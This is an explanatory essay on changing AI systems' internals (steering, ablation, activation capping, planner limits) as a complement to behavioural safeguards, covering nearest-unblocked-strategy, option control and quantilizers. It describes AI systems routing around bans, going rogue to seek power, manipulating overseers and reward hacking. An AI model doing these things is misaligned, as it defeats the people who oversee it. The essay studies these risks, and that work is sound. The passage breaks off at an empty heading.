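# Interventions on the Internal Structure of AI Systems as a Complement to Behavioural Oversight and Control

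## Restricting what a system does and changing how it works inside

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses actions, such as running a search or filling in a form, and ordinary software carries them out. For example, a company might give a travel-booking agent access to flight and hotel sites and a payment card. An employee types in where they need to be and when, and the agent looks up fares, puts together possible itineraries, picks one and pays for it.

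The company can limit this agent's spending by setting a cap on its card. If the cap is $800, the bank declines any larger charge. The bank doesn't need to know anything about the agent, and the cap would work the same way if a person or a ten-line script used the card. The company can also change how the agent chooses a booking. Engineers might stop it from assembling itineraries with more than two legs, change how it weighs price against arrival time, or, if a neural network makes the choice, alter the numbers the network computes along the way. An expensive itinerary may then never come up as a candidate, regardless of the card's limit.

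The spending cap is an action-level restriction, which limits what a system may do or output regardless of how it works inside. Permissions, output filters, human approval and shutdown are also action-level restrictions. All of these are behavioural safeguards, a broader category of methods that train, check or restrict a system through its inputs, outputs and actions. Changing how the agent forms or compares plans is an internal intervention, which is a deliberate change to a system's activations, weights or planning procedure.

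Safety training is hard to classify. It changes a network's weights, but the developer chooses only which answers to reward, and the training procedure finds weights that produce them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, groups safety training with filtering and prompting as a "black-box" method because the training neither inspects nor manipulates activations. Under the definitions above, it is a behavioural safeguard.

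### Planning components and world models

To change how the travel agent plans, an engineer has to know which part does the planning. This is often easy because engineers build the parts separately. A world model predicts what would follow from an action. For example, it might predict that if the agent books the 9.40 to Frankfurt, the traveller will land at 11.05 and miss the connection. A planning component proposes, compares or stores future actions, and queries the world model while doing so. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model "descriptive" and the planner "normative", since only the planner has an objective. Engineers can combine different planners with one world model, or different world models with one planner.

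The world model and the search can also fail separately. If the agent books a connection that nobody could make, its world model may have the wrong transfer time, or the model may be correct and the search may never have reached a better itinerary. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) classifies a failure as a search error if another planner with the same model, cost function and computing budget would have avoided it, and as a model error otherwise. *IMWM* (2026) found that search can limit performance even when prediction is perfect, in simulated tasks where most failed runs contained no candidate plan that reached the goal. Restricting one part can therefore have an effect where restricting the other has none.

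Most planners of this kind follow hand-written search rules. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the rules with a second neural network that learns to revise a plan step by step, but this network is still a separate module that an engineer can identify. The same paper cites work in which planning emerges within networks trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), without a designer building in a planner.

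World models have the same ambiguity. Some systems are given an explicit world model, and their designers decide where it sits. Other networks have no such module, yet researchers have reported map-like representations in some that learned to navigate. Good performance does not show that a network has a world model, since a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and it would be unhelpful to say that the table models the game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore proposes a criterion based on the network's internal state. On this criterion, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal state onto a simplified picture of the world. For example, the function might recover a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan from the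 activations of its network. The paper leaves aside whether the network also predicts the effects of actions, which planning requires.

In a large trained network, the planner and the world model may be spread over many layers, tangled together, or absent. If the network behind the travel agent only reproduces familiar booking patterns, it contains no plan to restrict, so a limit can only be placed on the card.

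### Powerful optimisation and lists of forbidden actions

Powerful optimisation is selection among many possible plans that is strong enough to find effective ones its designers did not foresee. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on the strength of such selection. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the outcome achieved, and compare that count with the total:

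bits of optimisation = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If a trip allows 1,048,576 itineraries and the agent books one of the best 16, it has exerted 16 bits of optimization. Commenters objected at the time that the measure does not count how many candidates the system had to try, and Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate it for most real problems. Still, it gives "stronger" a clear meaning, which is hitting a smaller target in a larger space.

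A fixed list of forbidden actions becomes less reliable as the system searches more thoroughly. Suppose the travel agent looks for the lowest fare among a million possible itineraries. A thousand are cheaper than all the others, but only because each includes a connection too short for anyone to make. The designers forbid 990 of these by name and miss the other ten. An agent that samples a hundred itineraries at random and books the cheapest permitted one will book one of those ten about once in a thousand trips. With the same list, an agent that samples a hundred thousand will do so on about two trips in three, and one that examines the full million will do so every time, because those ten are the cheapest itineraries still allowed.

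Writers on AI alignment call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The wiki article *nearest unblocked* gives three conditions under which to expect it. First, the system must be searching by some criterion, such as the consequences of its actions, that an action similar to the blocked one may also satisfy. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant alternatives. A designer who forbids the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check every other square for a substitute, but no one can check every alternative in travel, let alone in the wider world. Third, the system must lack an exact specification of what its designers value. Chess programs do not meet this condition, because the rules define a win completely.

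Where the conditions hold, the article recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. This is sensible, but a list of permitted bookings still restricts actions. The argument against lists of forbidden actions therefore supports better limits on actions at least as directly as it supports changing how the system works inside.

### Weights, activations and directions

If a system has a separate planner, an internal intervention can be as simple as editing a search rule. A language model has no such rule, so the intervention has to modify numbers, such as its weights or activations.

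A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. The arithmetic runs in layers, each taking the previous layer's results as its input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token's position, passes a vector, meaning a list of numbers, from layer to layer. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, this running vector is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

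new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention mostly moves information between positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer builds on the running total, an engineer can add or subtract a vector partway through, and the remaining layers will compute from the altered total.

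A direction is a vector in this space of activations that corresponds to a concept or tendency. Researchers usually find one by collecting activations while the model does something and while it does the opposite, then subtracting one average from the other. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model's ordinary assistant behaviour and its performances of several hundred role-played characters. For a direction v of length 1, the dot product h·v measures how far an activation h extends along that direction. The dot product is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

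The idea that concepts correspond to straight directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They say many concepts behave this way, while others follow curved surfaces or occupy several interacting subspaces.

### Steering, ablation and capping

Three operations on an activation h recur throughout this research. In each, v is a vector of length 1 and h′ is the activation the network carries forward.

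- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction: h′ = h + αv. A negative α pushes away from the concept.
- **Ablation** removes the direction: h′ = h − (h·v)v.
- **Capping** keeps the component h·v within a set range. For an upper limit τ, h′ = h − max(0, h·v − τ)v.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to illustrate these operations. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (4, 2). The component of h along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Steering with α = −2 gives (4, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 0.4), whose component along v is 2. Ablation subtracts the whole component and gives (4, 2) − (2.4, 3.2) = (1.6, −1.2), whose component along v is 0. Capping the component at τ = 3 subtracts only the excess of 1 and gives (3.4, 1.2). All three operations leave the component perpendicular to v, along (0.8, −0.6), unchanged at 2.

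The operations differ more sharply on an activation that hardly expresses the concept, such as (3, −1), whose component along v is 1.

| Operation | Start: (4, 2), component 4 | Start: (3, −1), component 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = −2 | (2.8, 0.4), component 2 | (1.8, −2.6), component −1 |
| Ablation | (1.6, −1.2), component 0 | (2.4, −1.8), component 0 |
| Capping, τ = 3 | (3.4, 1.2), component 3 | (3, −1), component 1: no change |

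Steering pushes the second activation past zero, into the opposite of the concept, even though it needed no correction, whereas capping leaves it unchanged. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) chose capping for this reason in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They wanted to disturb a model's reasoning only when it moved too far along an unwanted direction. The limit can also be a minimum. Lu and colleagues, who introduced activation capping, wanted to keep models close to their ordinary assistant behaviour, so their main formula keeps the component from falling below a set value.

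Researchers must also decide where in the network to act. Meek and colleagues worked at a single layer, while Lu and colleagues capped 8 neighbouring layers of a 64-layer model and 16 of an 80-layer one. For ablation, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes the direction at three points in every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write it back. These interventions act while the network runs and leave its weights unchanged. Editing the weights is also an internal intervention, and it lasts until someone reverses it.

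Any of these operations can have an off-target effect, meaning an unintended change in behaviour. One likely source is overlap between concepts' directions. Networks may represent more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles. If a second concept's direction u has a dot product of 0.1 with v, subtracting four units along v also lowers the reading along u by 0.4.

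### What a network contains and what it uses

Before intervening on a plan, a researcher has to find it. The tool that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations without changing them. To find the travel agent's intended destination, a researcher would record activations over many requests, label each with the city the agent went on to book, and train the probe to predict the label. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the activation vector and W and b are learned in training, and picks the city with the highest score. If the probe predicts well on new requests, the destination can be decoded from the activations.

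Information that can be decoded from a network's activations may never be used by the network, because activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the destination, such as the currency of the fare. A large enough probe can succeed by memorising noise, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report how much better the first one performs.

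Finding out what the information does requires changing it and watching the behaviour, for example by ablating the direction that the probe found. If bookings go wrong, the network was relying on something there. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another pathway. A positive result also needs a control, since removing almost anything might disrupt a network slightly. *A Capitulation Direction* therefore also ablates a direction that had failed its earlier checks, because if that changed behaviour as well, the effect would not be specific to the first direction.

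Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Give the travel agent two requests that match except that one says Lisbon and the other Porto. Record the activations on the Lisbon request. Then run the Porto request, and at a chosen layer and position swap in the recorded Lisbon values, letting everything after that point compute as usual. If the agent now books Lisbon, the swapped activations carried information that the network acts on. Researchers usually score the effect as a difference:

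effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

Here M is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the network favours Porto over Lisbon. If M falls from 4 to −3, the effect is 7. If it stays at 4, the researcher has patched the wrong place, or a copy elsewhere has made up for the change.

A probe that reads out an agent's next three steps may be useful for monitoring, but deleting the information it reads will not restrict the agent's planning unless the network uses that information to choose its actions.

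### Where a restriction can go

An intervention point is the part of a system where a restriction applies. There are five distinct intervention points. A system with separate modules may expose all of them. In a single trained network, only the action output is certain to be present, and finding the others requires the methods just described.

- **Goal:** what the system selects plans for. The travel agent could minimise total travel time instead of price.
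- **World model:** what the system predicts would follow from an action. Engineers could withhold fares for a class of ticket, so that the agent cannot work out what such a booking would cost.
- **Plan:** the sequence of future actions that the system has formed or stored. Engineers could delete a step from a draft itinerary before the agent acts on it.
- **Search:** how the system generates and compares candidate plans. A limit could apply to how many itineraries it considers, or to how many legs each may have.
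- **Action output:** what the system finally does. The spending cap on the card applies here.

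## The argument for limiting how plans are made

Four of those five points come before the system outputs an action. *Constraining Minds, Not Goals*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend), argues for placing restrictions there. It reports no experiments. Its argument depends on a series of premises about what planning is and how much of it engineers could come to understand, and critics of related proposals have disputed most of these premises.

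### Bounding optimisation instead of aligning goals

The essay splits the alignment problem into two tasks. Goal-alignment means giving a system the right values. Optimisation-bounding means finding the smallest set of limits on reasoning and planning that would prevent disaster even if the values are somewhat wrong. The essay focuses on the second task because it may be easier and because fewer people have tried it.

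A "bounded" system, in the essay's sense, must still be able to perform a pivotal act, which is alignment researchers' term for one achievement big enough to end the danger from other AI systems. Severely limiting the system's computing time would make it safer only by making it useless for that purpose. The limits must instead change which plans the system comes up with and leave its engineering skill intact.

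The essay illustrates the idea with several possible limits. A cap on plan complexity restricts the system to short plans. A concept budget makes it solve its task with as few abstract ideas as possible. Causal isolation keeps a plan's effects inside a fixed region of space and time. For the travel agent, these might mean planning at most two legs per itinerary, reasoning about airports and fares but never about the habits of whoever approves expenses, and affecting nothing except one booking. According to the essay, nobody knows which set of limits would be enough. The essay concludes that if some set rules out dangerous optimisation, and if engineers can build that set into the way a system reasons, then the system will be safe to use on very hard problems even if its values are imperfect.

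### Limits on effects and limits on reasoning

A designer might pursue the same aim without looking inside the system. The designer would compare the world if the agent did nothing with the world under the agent's plan, and reject any plan for which the two differ too much. Impact penalties work roughly this way. The method applies to any system, whatever its design, and the essay presents this generality as both an attraction and a weakness. Someone has to specify which differences matter and how far they may spread. The essay argues that doing this without a model of how the agent represents the world is like trying to restrict an object's motion without knowing how it can move.

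Some limits can be stated briefly when a system's parts are known. "Compare at most a thousand itineraries" is one line in a planner, but no rule about finished bookings could express it. The essay relies heavily on this point. According to the essay, good limits on an agent's effects exist, but a designer who understands the architecture should find limits on reasoning much easier to see and write down. It also argues that the two approaches are compatible, since one limits what the agent does in the world and the other limits how it thinks, and that understanding the architecture is the quickest way to learn "where the leash can be attached".

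A limit inside the planner can briefly specify how much planning happens and what form it takes. But the travel company wants to rule out bookings that hurt it, and the essay gives no reason to expect that such bookings have a shorter description inside the planner than at the payment card.

### A chess program that may not sacrifice its queen

The essay's one worked example is a chess program that uses tree search. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. An engineer who can't follow the evaluation function can still edit the search so that it never considers a move that sacrifices the queen. The essay presents this as a deliberately trivial example of how someone can block a whole class of plans by changing how the program generates them, without evaluating them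 all.

To write the rule, though, the engineer has to define a sacrifice. Suppose the rule forbids moving the queen to a square where an enemy piece can capture it. This doesn't cover Légal's mate, an opening trap in which White sacrifices the queen without moving it. A white knight shields the queen from a black bishop, and White moves the knight away to take a pawn. If Black captures the queen, White gives checkmate two moves later. The engineer can widen the rule to forbid any move that leaves the queen open to capture, but this also forbids most ordinary exchanges of queens, and the search then finds plans that give up a rook instead.

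The program picks the highest-scoring line among those that remain, just as the travel agent booked the cheapest itinerary still allowed. It does this without any mechanism for opposing the rule.

The online encyclopaedia Arbital, whose conditions for expecting this problem came up earlier, tells a longer version of the story. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. With more computing power it begins to consider giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from any outcome in which it does that. Everything looks fine until the AI becomes capable enough to think of cocaine, then of drugs nobody has invented yet, then of paying humans to do the job. Each round follows the same formula:

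new objective = old objective + penalty for the behaviour just seen

Each patch passes its test because the programmers can test it only against the options the AI can consider at the time. Arbital adds that people often respond to laws in the same way, replacing a banned profitable scheme with a similar one that just satisfies the letter of the ban. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* pointed to a software example, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. The patches were changes to the game's rules, and several times the program found a similar strategy that the new rules allowed.

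Moving a ban from the system's actions to its internals does not avoid this problem. The patches in Arbital's story are edits to the AI's own goal, which is about as far inside as an intervention can go, and the ban on queen sacrifices sits inside the search. In both cases the system still prefers what its designers excluded, and it still looks for the best remaining way to get it.

The chess example also makes the proposal look better than it is, because the program's goal is exactly what its designers want and its next-best move is harmless. The essay proposes limits for systems whose goals may be wrong, where the next-best plan could be as bad as the first.

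### Replies to the routing-around objection

*Chaining the evil genie*, a defence of constraints on AI goals, argues that the objection sets too high a standard. It points out that seizing power would only be a means to an AI's real goal. Designers therefore only need to make the harmful route less attractive to the AI than another, even if some loopholes remain.

Whether this works depends on which plans it makes less attractive to the system. Penalties on named behaviours leave the same gap as the travel agent's list of forbidden itineraries, because they miss harmful plans that nobody thought to list. A measure that made every harmful variant less attractive than the intended plan would solve the problem, and tighter security might do that for some kinds of plans.

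The learning-patches post discusses whether an AI could learn restrictions from examples. After seeing enough examples about things like broken vases, it might infer quite different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning children. The post leaves open whether examples can cover enough cases, and whether the AI would instead learn to manipulate the people supplying them. A commenter on the post thought the problem was exaggerated, since people who patch today's much simpler systems usually know them well enough to write a fairly general patch. That may be true, but it applies to systems whose options their engineers can survey.

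Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a different reply in the comments on Arbital's article. He argued that nobody sensible will build a system that maximises something explicitly defined and then add exceptions, because such designs look doomed for many reasons at once. The problem is then a reason to avoid that whole type of design. The reply on Arbital's side was that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich space of options, whatever their designers call it. If Christiano is right, the essay has a difficulty too, because its approach looks much like the design he rejected. It accepts a goal that may be wrong and relies on limits to contain the result.

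The essay's answer to these problems is to cap plan length or the number of concepts. Such a cap isn't a list of exceptions, so a search has no neighbouring exception to find. But the cap will only help if dangerous plans are the long and complicated ones, and if engineers can find where to apply it.

### Do general intelligences share a structure?

A theory of where to attach limits would be of little use if every system needed a different one. The essay supposes that any system good at many different tasks will have something like concepts, a predictive model of the world and a loop that searches over plans. It compares this to writing an interpreter for the programming language LISP, where endless programs would work but only a few are elegant. The theory should cover present neural networks, hand-written symbolic programs and future designs. If a system has the three features above and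 the theory fails to describe it, the essay counts the theory as wrong or at least incomplete.

The LISP comparison is weaker than it looks because the people who write interpreters care about elegance. Training selects only for good outputs, so it could produce any of the countless inelegant programs that give them.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a stronger version of the premise. It treats general intelligence as a distinct kind of system, which a machine either has or lacks, and holds that machines without it can't have truly transformative capabilities. When a reader objected in the discussion that this view had no basis, the reply cited evidence about people. For instance, people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, and in some situations people act approximately like rational agents. This is real evidence, but it all comes from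 one species with one basic brain design, so it can't show what a human brain has in common with a machine that arose in a completely different way.

Even a true theory of shared parts might leave out what matters most. In *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Johannes Mayer proposes a programme close to the essay's. He would design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of producing them through training, then use the result for one narrow pivotal task, such as copying a human mind into a computer. A commenter agreed with the basic logic but warned that it could lead to explanations like this one of how somebody gets a sofa through a doorway: an object-recognition faculty passes the sofa's shape to a mathematical faculty, which finds a rotation and sends it to a motor-planning faculty. That account may be correct, but it doesn't explain where the concept of a sofa came from or why the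 person would rather not scratch the door. Mayer accepted the point and said the main problem to solve was how to construct world models.

### Understanding the machinery while the world model stays opaque

Mayer wants people to understand the algorithms that build a powerful system's world model, update it and consult it during planning. Mayer doesn't expect anyone to read the world model itself, which would be far too large. The algorithms would stay fixed while only the world model changes, so that engineers can reason about what the system will do.

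Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to Mayer with the central objection that AI systems already look like this. The code that trains and runs a language model is ordinary and legible, and only the contents of the trained weights are opaque. A system with a hand-written tree search is legible in the same sense. In any such system, every module, including the world model and the planner, can work as its designers intended while the system as a whole produces a plan to wipe out humanity.

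This objection is hard to answer for a language model. The code that runs it specifies how to multiply matrices, while whatever planning the model does is in the weights, which are opaque. The essay's premise that engineers can understand the reasoning machinery is more plausible for a system with a separate planner, because the legible code includes the search. The premise therefore assumes a kind of design that most current language models do not have.

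Mayer replied that an opaque world model might not matter if the code that generates it guarantees certain properties, such as the absence of dangerous minds in the model. Mayer admitted not knowing which property would achieve this, and Byrnes doubted that one exists at that level. The difference between advising people and manipulating them matters greatly for safety, as does the difference between a clever solution and a way of gaming the reward, but neither seems to depend on the format in which a system stores its knowledge. Byrnes suggested checking this by assuming that the world model is a Bayesian network (a well-understood diagram of probabilities) and seeing which safety properties follow, but nobody in the exchange named one.

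The essay's proposed limits also differ in how much of the opaque part an engineer must read. Counting the steps in a plan requires almost no reading, since an engineer can count them without knowing what they mean. A concept budget is harder, because someone must first decide what counts as one concept. Arbital notes that "poisonous" is a single word for an extremely complicated region of chemical space. If a system has learnt one concept for an elaborate scheme, it could use the whole scheme and have it count as only one concept.

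Causal isolation is the most demanding of these limits. To check that a plan affects nothing outside a laboratory, an engineer has to know which parts of the world model represent things outside the laboratory, and the essay predicts that this content will remain unreadable. Causal isolation is also the limit most directly concerned with harm, so it matters that it requires the understanding the essay's approach was meant to avoid. The limits that require the least understanding are the least relevant to harm.

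### Excluding dangerous plans and keeping useful ones

Mayer gave two examples of what an engineer could do with a legible system. The engineer could reduce the depth of its search, or have it work out the fewest concepts a task requires and use only those. Mayer suggested that a system using few enough concepts would be unable to think about manipulating people, even if its world model contained the relevant knowledge.

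Byrnes called the ability to limit search depth "basically useless" for safety. Nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans begin, or whether they are deeper than the intended ones. In the travel agent example, the unwanted plan can easily be the shallower one. A first-class seat on a non-stop flight has one leg and may be the most expensive booking available, while the cheap itinerary through two airports has three legs. A cap of two legs would rule out the cheap itinerary but still allow the first-class seat.

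Mayer maintained that limiting a search one understands is still better than limiting the computing power of a black box, because the engineer can work out what a given search depth implies. That seems right but incomplete. An engineer who knows how tree search works can predict that a program limited to four moves will miss a five-move combination, but can't predict whether a harmful plan will take five moves or two.

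A concept budget has a different problem: harmful ideas can be useful. Byrnes gave the example of designing a better solar cell, where the best approach may well involve manipulating people to raise money for more experiments. A budget that allows whatever the task needs might therefore allow manipulation. It is also unclear how to keep people out of the system's thinking. An algorithm that can learn about cars from a street scene will also learn about humans. Developers could remove humans from the training data, search for them in the world model or confine them to a separate module. Byrnes expected each approach to have its own problems: searching the world model requires being able to read it, and people would probably turn up in the other modules anyway.

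Limits on how a system plans can rule out good plans even when they work as intended. In the smothered mate, a player moves the queen next to a king in the corner, a rook has to capture it, and a knight then delivers mate because the king's own pieces block every escape. A program that never considers sacrificing its queen will never find this. Losing an occasional chess game matters little, but when a system has to solve a problem beyond human ability, nobody can tell in advance whether the limit has ruled out the only solution.

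The research could also be dangerous. Thane Ruthenis argued in the same discussion that a robust theory of how to align a general intelligence would be easy to turn into instructions for building one. Byrnes added that a system built on well-understood algorithms would probably need much less computing power than today's, so many more people could run it. Mayer proposed keeping any such code secret. Mayer also thought, and Ruthenis agreed, that some knowledge would help much more with safety than with construction, such as knowing in theory how to build an AI that lets people switch it off.

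### Directing, limiting and opposing

How well a restriction protects people also depends on whether the system would work against it. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures on this basis. Directing means that the AI wants to do the right thing in some domain, so if it is given internet access, it will do something good with it. Limiting means that the AI doesn't think or act in domains where its designers haven't finished aligning it. A limited AI will leave internet access alone because nobody has approved the internet as something to think about. Opposing means stopping the AI from doing the wrong thing, on the assumption that it would if it could, for example by disconnecting the computer and shielding it from radio signals.

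Arbital advises designers to rely on the first two and keep opposition as a fallback, because nobody should run a search for ways to hurt people and then try to make it find nothing. An AI with a shutdown button, for example, should either want the button to reflect its operators' decisions or never think about the button. A lever that cuts the building's electricity is also worth having, but no design should depend on it.

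The spending cap on the travel agent's card is opposition in this sense. An internal restriction can also be opposition rather than direction or limitation, as the chess example shows. The program with the forbidden queen sacrifice still searches the same positions with the same goal, and the rule makes part of that search fail. To limit the program in Arbital's sense, its designers would have to stop the search from running in the domain at all. A cap on plan length doesn't do that either, because it applies equally in domains where the system is safe and in domains where it isn't.

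### Controlling motives and controlling options

Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* considers when an AI would choose to go rogue, meaning to seek power against its developers' wishes. An AI would do so when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best acceptable one. The paper distinguishes two ways to address this: motivation control, which changes what the AI wants, and option control, which holds its motives fixed and changes what it can do or what it gains by cooperating.

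An AI's options depend in turn on its capabilities, which are internal to it, and on its environment, which is external. The environment includes oversight, like the guards in a prison, and static barriers, like the bars. Applying the split between internal and external variables to motives as well gives four types of measure:

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation** | Replace the goal that the planner works towards | Reward good answers during training |
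| **Options** | Remove a capability, or cap the complexity of plans | Cap spending, or have people review actions |

The essay's proposals are in the lower left. Carlsmith thinks measures of this type matter a good deal for systems below superintelligence, and mentions editing a model's internals as one way to remove dangerous knowledge. But they can't be the whole answer. A superintelligence is by definition far better than humans at every cognitive task, so a system that is restricted from being that good at any one of them is no longer a superintelligence. A fair reply is that the essay's goal is only a system powerful enough to solve particular engineering problems, which is in the range where Carlsmith expects capability control to help.

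The main difficulty with the lower right is what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies, plans that humans couldn't have thought of or couldn't recognise as harmful while they unfold. A sufficiently secure environment could in principle still contain a superintelligence, but Carlsmith expects that building such an environment would take superhuman help. By that stage, developers would probably also need a mature science of motivation control.

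A chess comparison from a commenter on the forum LessWrong shows why people find the left-hand column attractive. Suppose someone wants a chess engine to walk its king to the centre of the board before it wins. Rewriting the engine's goal to include this is fiddly but possible. Forcing the king there by playing against the engine means outplaying it, which most people can't do even against a fairly modest engine.

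### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed changing the goal in this way inside a trained network, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that the network contains a concept that would make a good target, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search, which can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan. Engineers with good enough tools for reading networks would find both and connect the search to the concept. Researchers have since tried making this connection in small agents. Unlike the essay's limits, the proposal leaves the search at full strength, so a mistake about the target would do much more harm.

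Trained networks may not contain a separable search at all. One argument for this doubt is that training favours programs that map inputs directly to responses, as a thermostat does, over algorithms that list options and compare them. The counter-argument is that a search that handles many tasks needs fewer parameters than a separate rule for each. The remaining parameters can then take many different values without spoiling the result, so training is more likely to find such a network. Both arguments are about what training tends to find, and neither establishes what is inside any particular network.

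A network might also search in a way that is hard to retarget. Efficient search relies on heuristics, rules of thumb about which options are worth considering, so changing only the goal would leave the search exploring the wrong options. For example, the chess engine Stockfish has excellent heuristics for winning, but they would be useless for keeping as many pawns as possible. Its stored tables of endgame results would also have to be recomputed for the new goal.

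Wentworth expects a general-purpose search to produce its own heuristics or draw on a stock that works for many goals, and cites people as evidence. The follow-up post *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) discusses why training might produce such a search. In discussing the original proposal, Wentworth listed what one colleague had done over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for a website and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Somebody who can do all that evidently has a search that accepts new goals. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that anyone could retarget an adult by editing the brain directly. The two observations are compatible, because people changing goals when asked shows that the search accepts new goals through its usual inputs, but not that there is one place in the brain where an engineer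 could write a new goal in.

Other alignment methods can work with less precise interpretability tools. If two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, even a crude reading of one debater's activations might help the judge, whereas retargeting requires the exact location of both the search and its target. Still, identifying a search's target would be valuable even if nobody could edit it directly, since developers could retrain the network and check whether the target had changed.

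The most direct doubt about limits to planning is that, whether a network compares ten plans or a million, most of the selection may happen in generating the candidates. On Yudkowsky's measure, choosing the best of ten random itineraries contributes a little over 3 bits of optimisation. If an agent compares only ten itineraries but its final choice is as good as the best of a million random ones, which is about 20 bits, then the process that proposed the ten supplied nearly all the rest. A cap on how many plans the network compares would not limit that process.

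## What a limit on the planner adds to a filter on actions

The protection a cap on selection gives depends on what the proposing process tends to propose. A small mathematical model makes this exact. The process proposes plan a with probability D(a), where D is the base distribution. A score U(a) ranks the plans, as price ranks the travel agent's itineraries. Each plan also has a harm c(a), zero or greater, that the score does not count. A filter on actions blocks some harmful plans and misses others.

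A maximiser takes the highest-scoring plan that the filter allows, as the travel agent did when it examined all million itineraries.

### Picking at random from the best plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from that group at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the human. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses among things a human might do.

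Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and the proof is short. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. The plans in the top group have a total base probability of q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes the group add up to 1. A plan inside the group therefore has Q(a) = D(a)/q. A plan outside it has Q(a) = 0, and a plan on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than D(a)/q. So for every plan:

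Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by the harm c(a) and adding up over all plans gives the bound:

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The proof doesn't depend on which plans are harmful or where the score ranks them, so the bound holds even if the score ranks every harmful plan above all the others.

A simpler procedure with almost the same property is to draw n plans from the base distribution D and take the one with the highest score. This can pick plan a only if a is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × D(a). The expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution. The best of 100 samples has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but it is a little less selective, because in about 37% of cases none of the samples comes from the top 1%.

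### A million plans and a filter that misses ten

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000,000 equally likely plans, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 90 of those.

| How the planner chooses | Chance of harm without the filter | Chance of harm with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One plan at random | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | at most 1% | at most about 0.1% |
| Best of 100 samples | at most about 1% | at most about 0.1% |
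| Maximiser | up to 100% | up to 100% |

The top 1% contains 10,000 plans. In the worst case, all 100 harmful plans are among them, and the quantilizer picks one with probability 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. With the filter, only ten harmful plans remain, and that probability falls to about 0.1%. In the worst case for the maximiser, one of those ten has the highest score of the permitted plans, so the maximiser picks it every time despite the filter.

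The filter cuts the quantilizer's bound to a tenth because the quantilizer's limited selection keeps the filter's test results informative. In tests on random harmful plans, the filter misses 10% of them. A maximiser works down the ranking until a plan passes, so any harmful plan it ends up with is one that the filter misses. Because the maximiser doesn't pick plans at random, the 10% figure doesn't show how often it will end up with a harmful one.

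A quantilizer that selects from the top 1% of the base distribution can make any set of plans at most 100 times as common. Plans that are harmful and missed by the filter make up 0.001% of the base distribution, so the quantilizer has at most a 0.1% chance of choosing one. The filter's 10% miss rate may not hold for the top 1%. If the ten missed plans are in the top 1% and the 90 blocked ones are not, the filter never stops anything the quantilizer would have chosen. The 0.1% bound holds even then, because it depends on how common missed harmful plans are among all plans.

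To be 95% confident that harmful plans that the filter misses make up less than 1 in 100,000 of the base distribution, a developer would have to check about 300,000 plans drawn at random from it and find no such plans. The check would also have to recognise harm more reliably than the filter does.

The same inequality applies to rare good plans. If only ten of the million plans would solve a hard problem, the quantilizer finds one at most 0.1% of the time. This is a difficulty for the informal case for bounding optimisation, in which bounded systems are meant to solve problems that people cannot.

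### A thousand decisions

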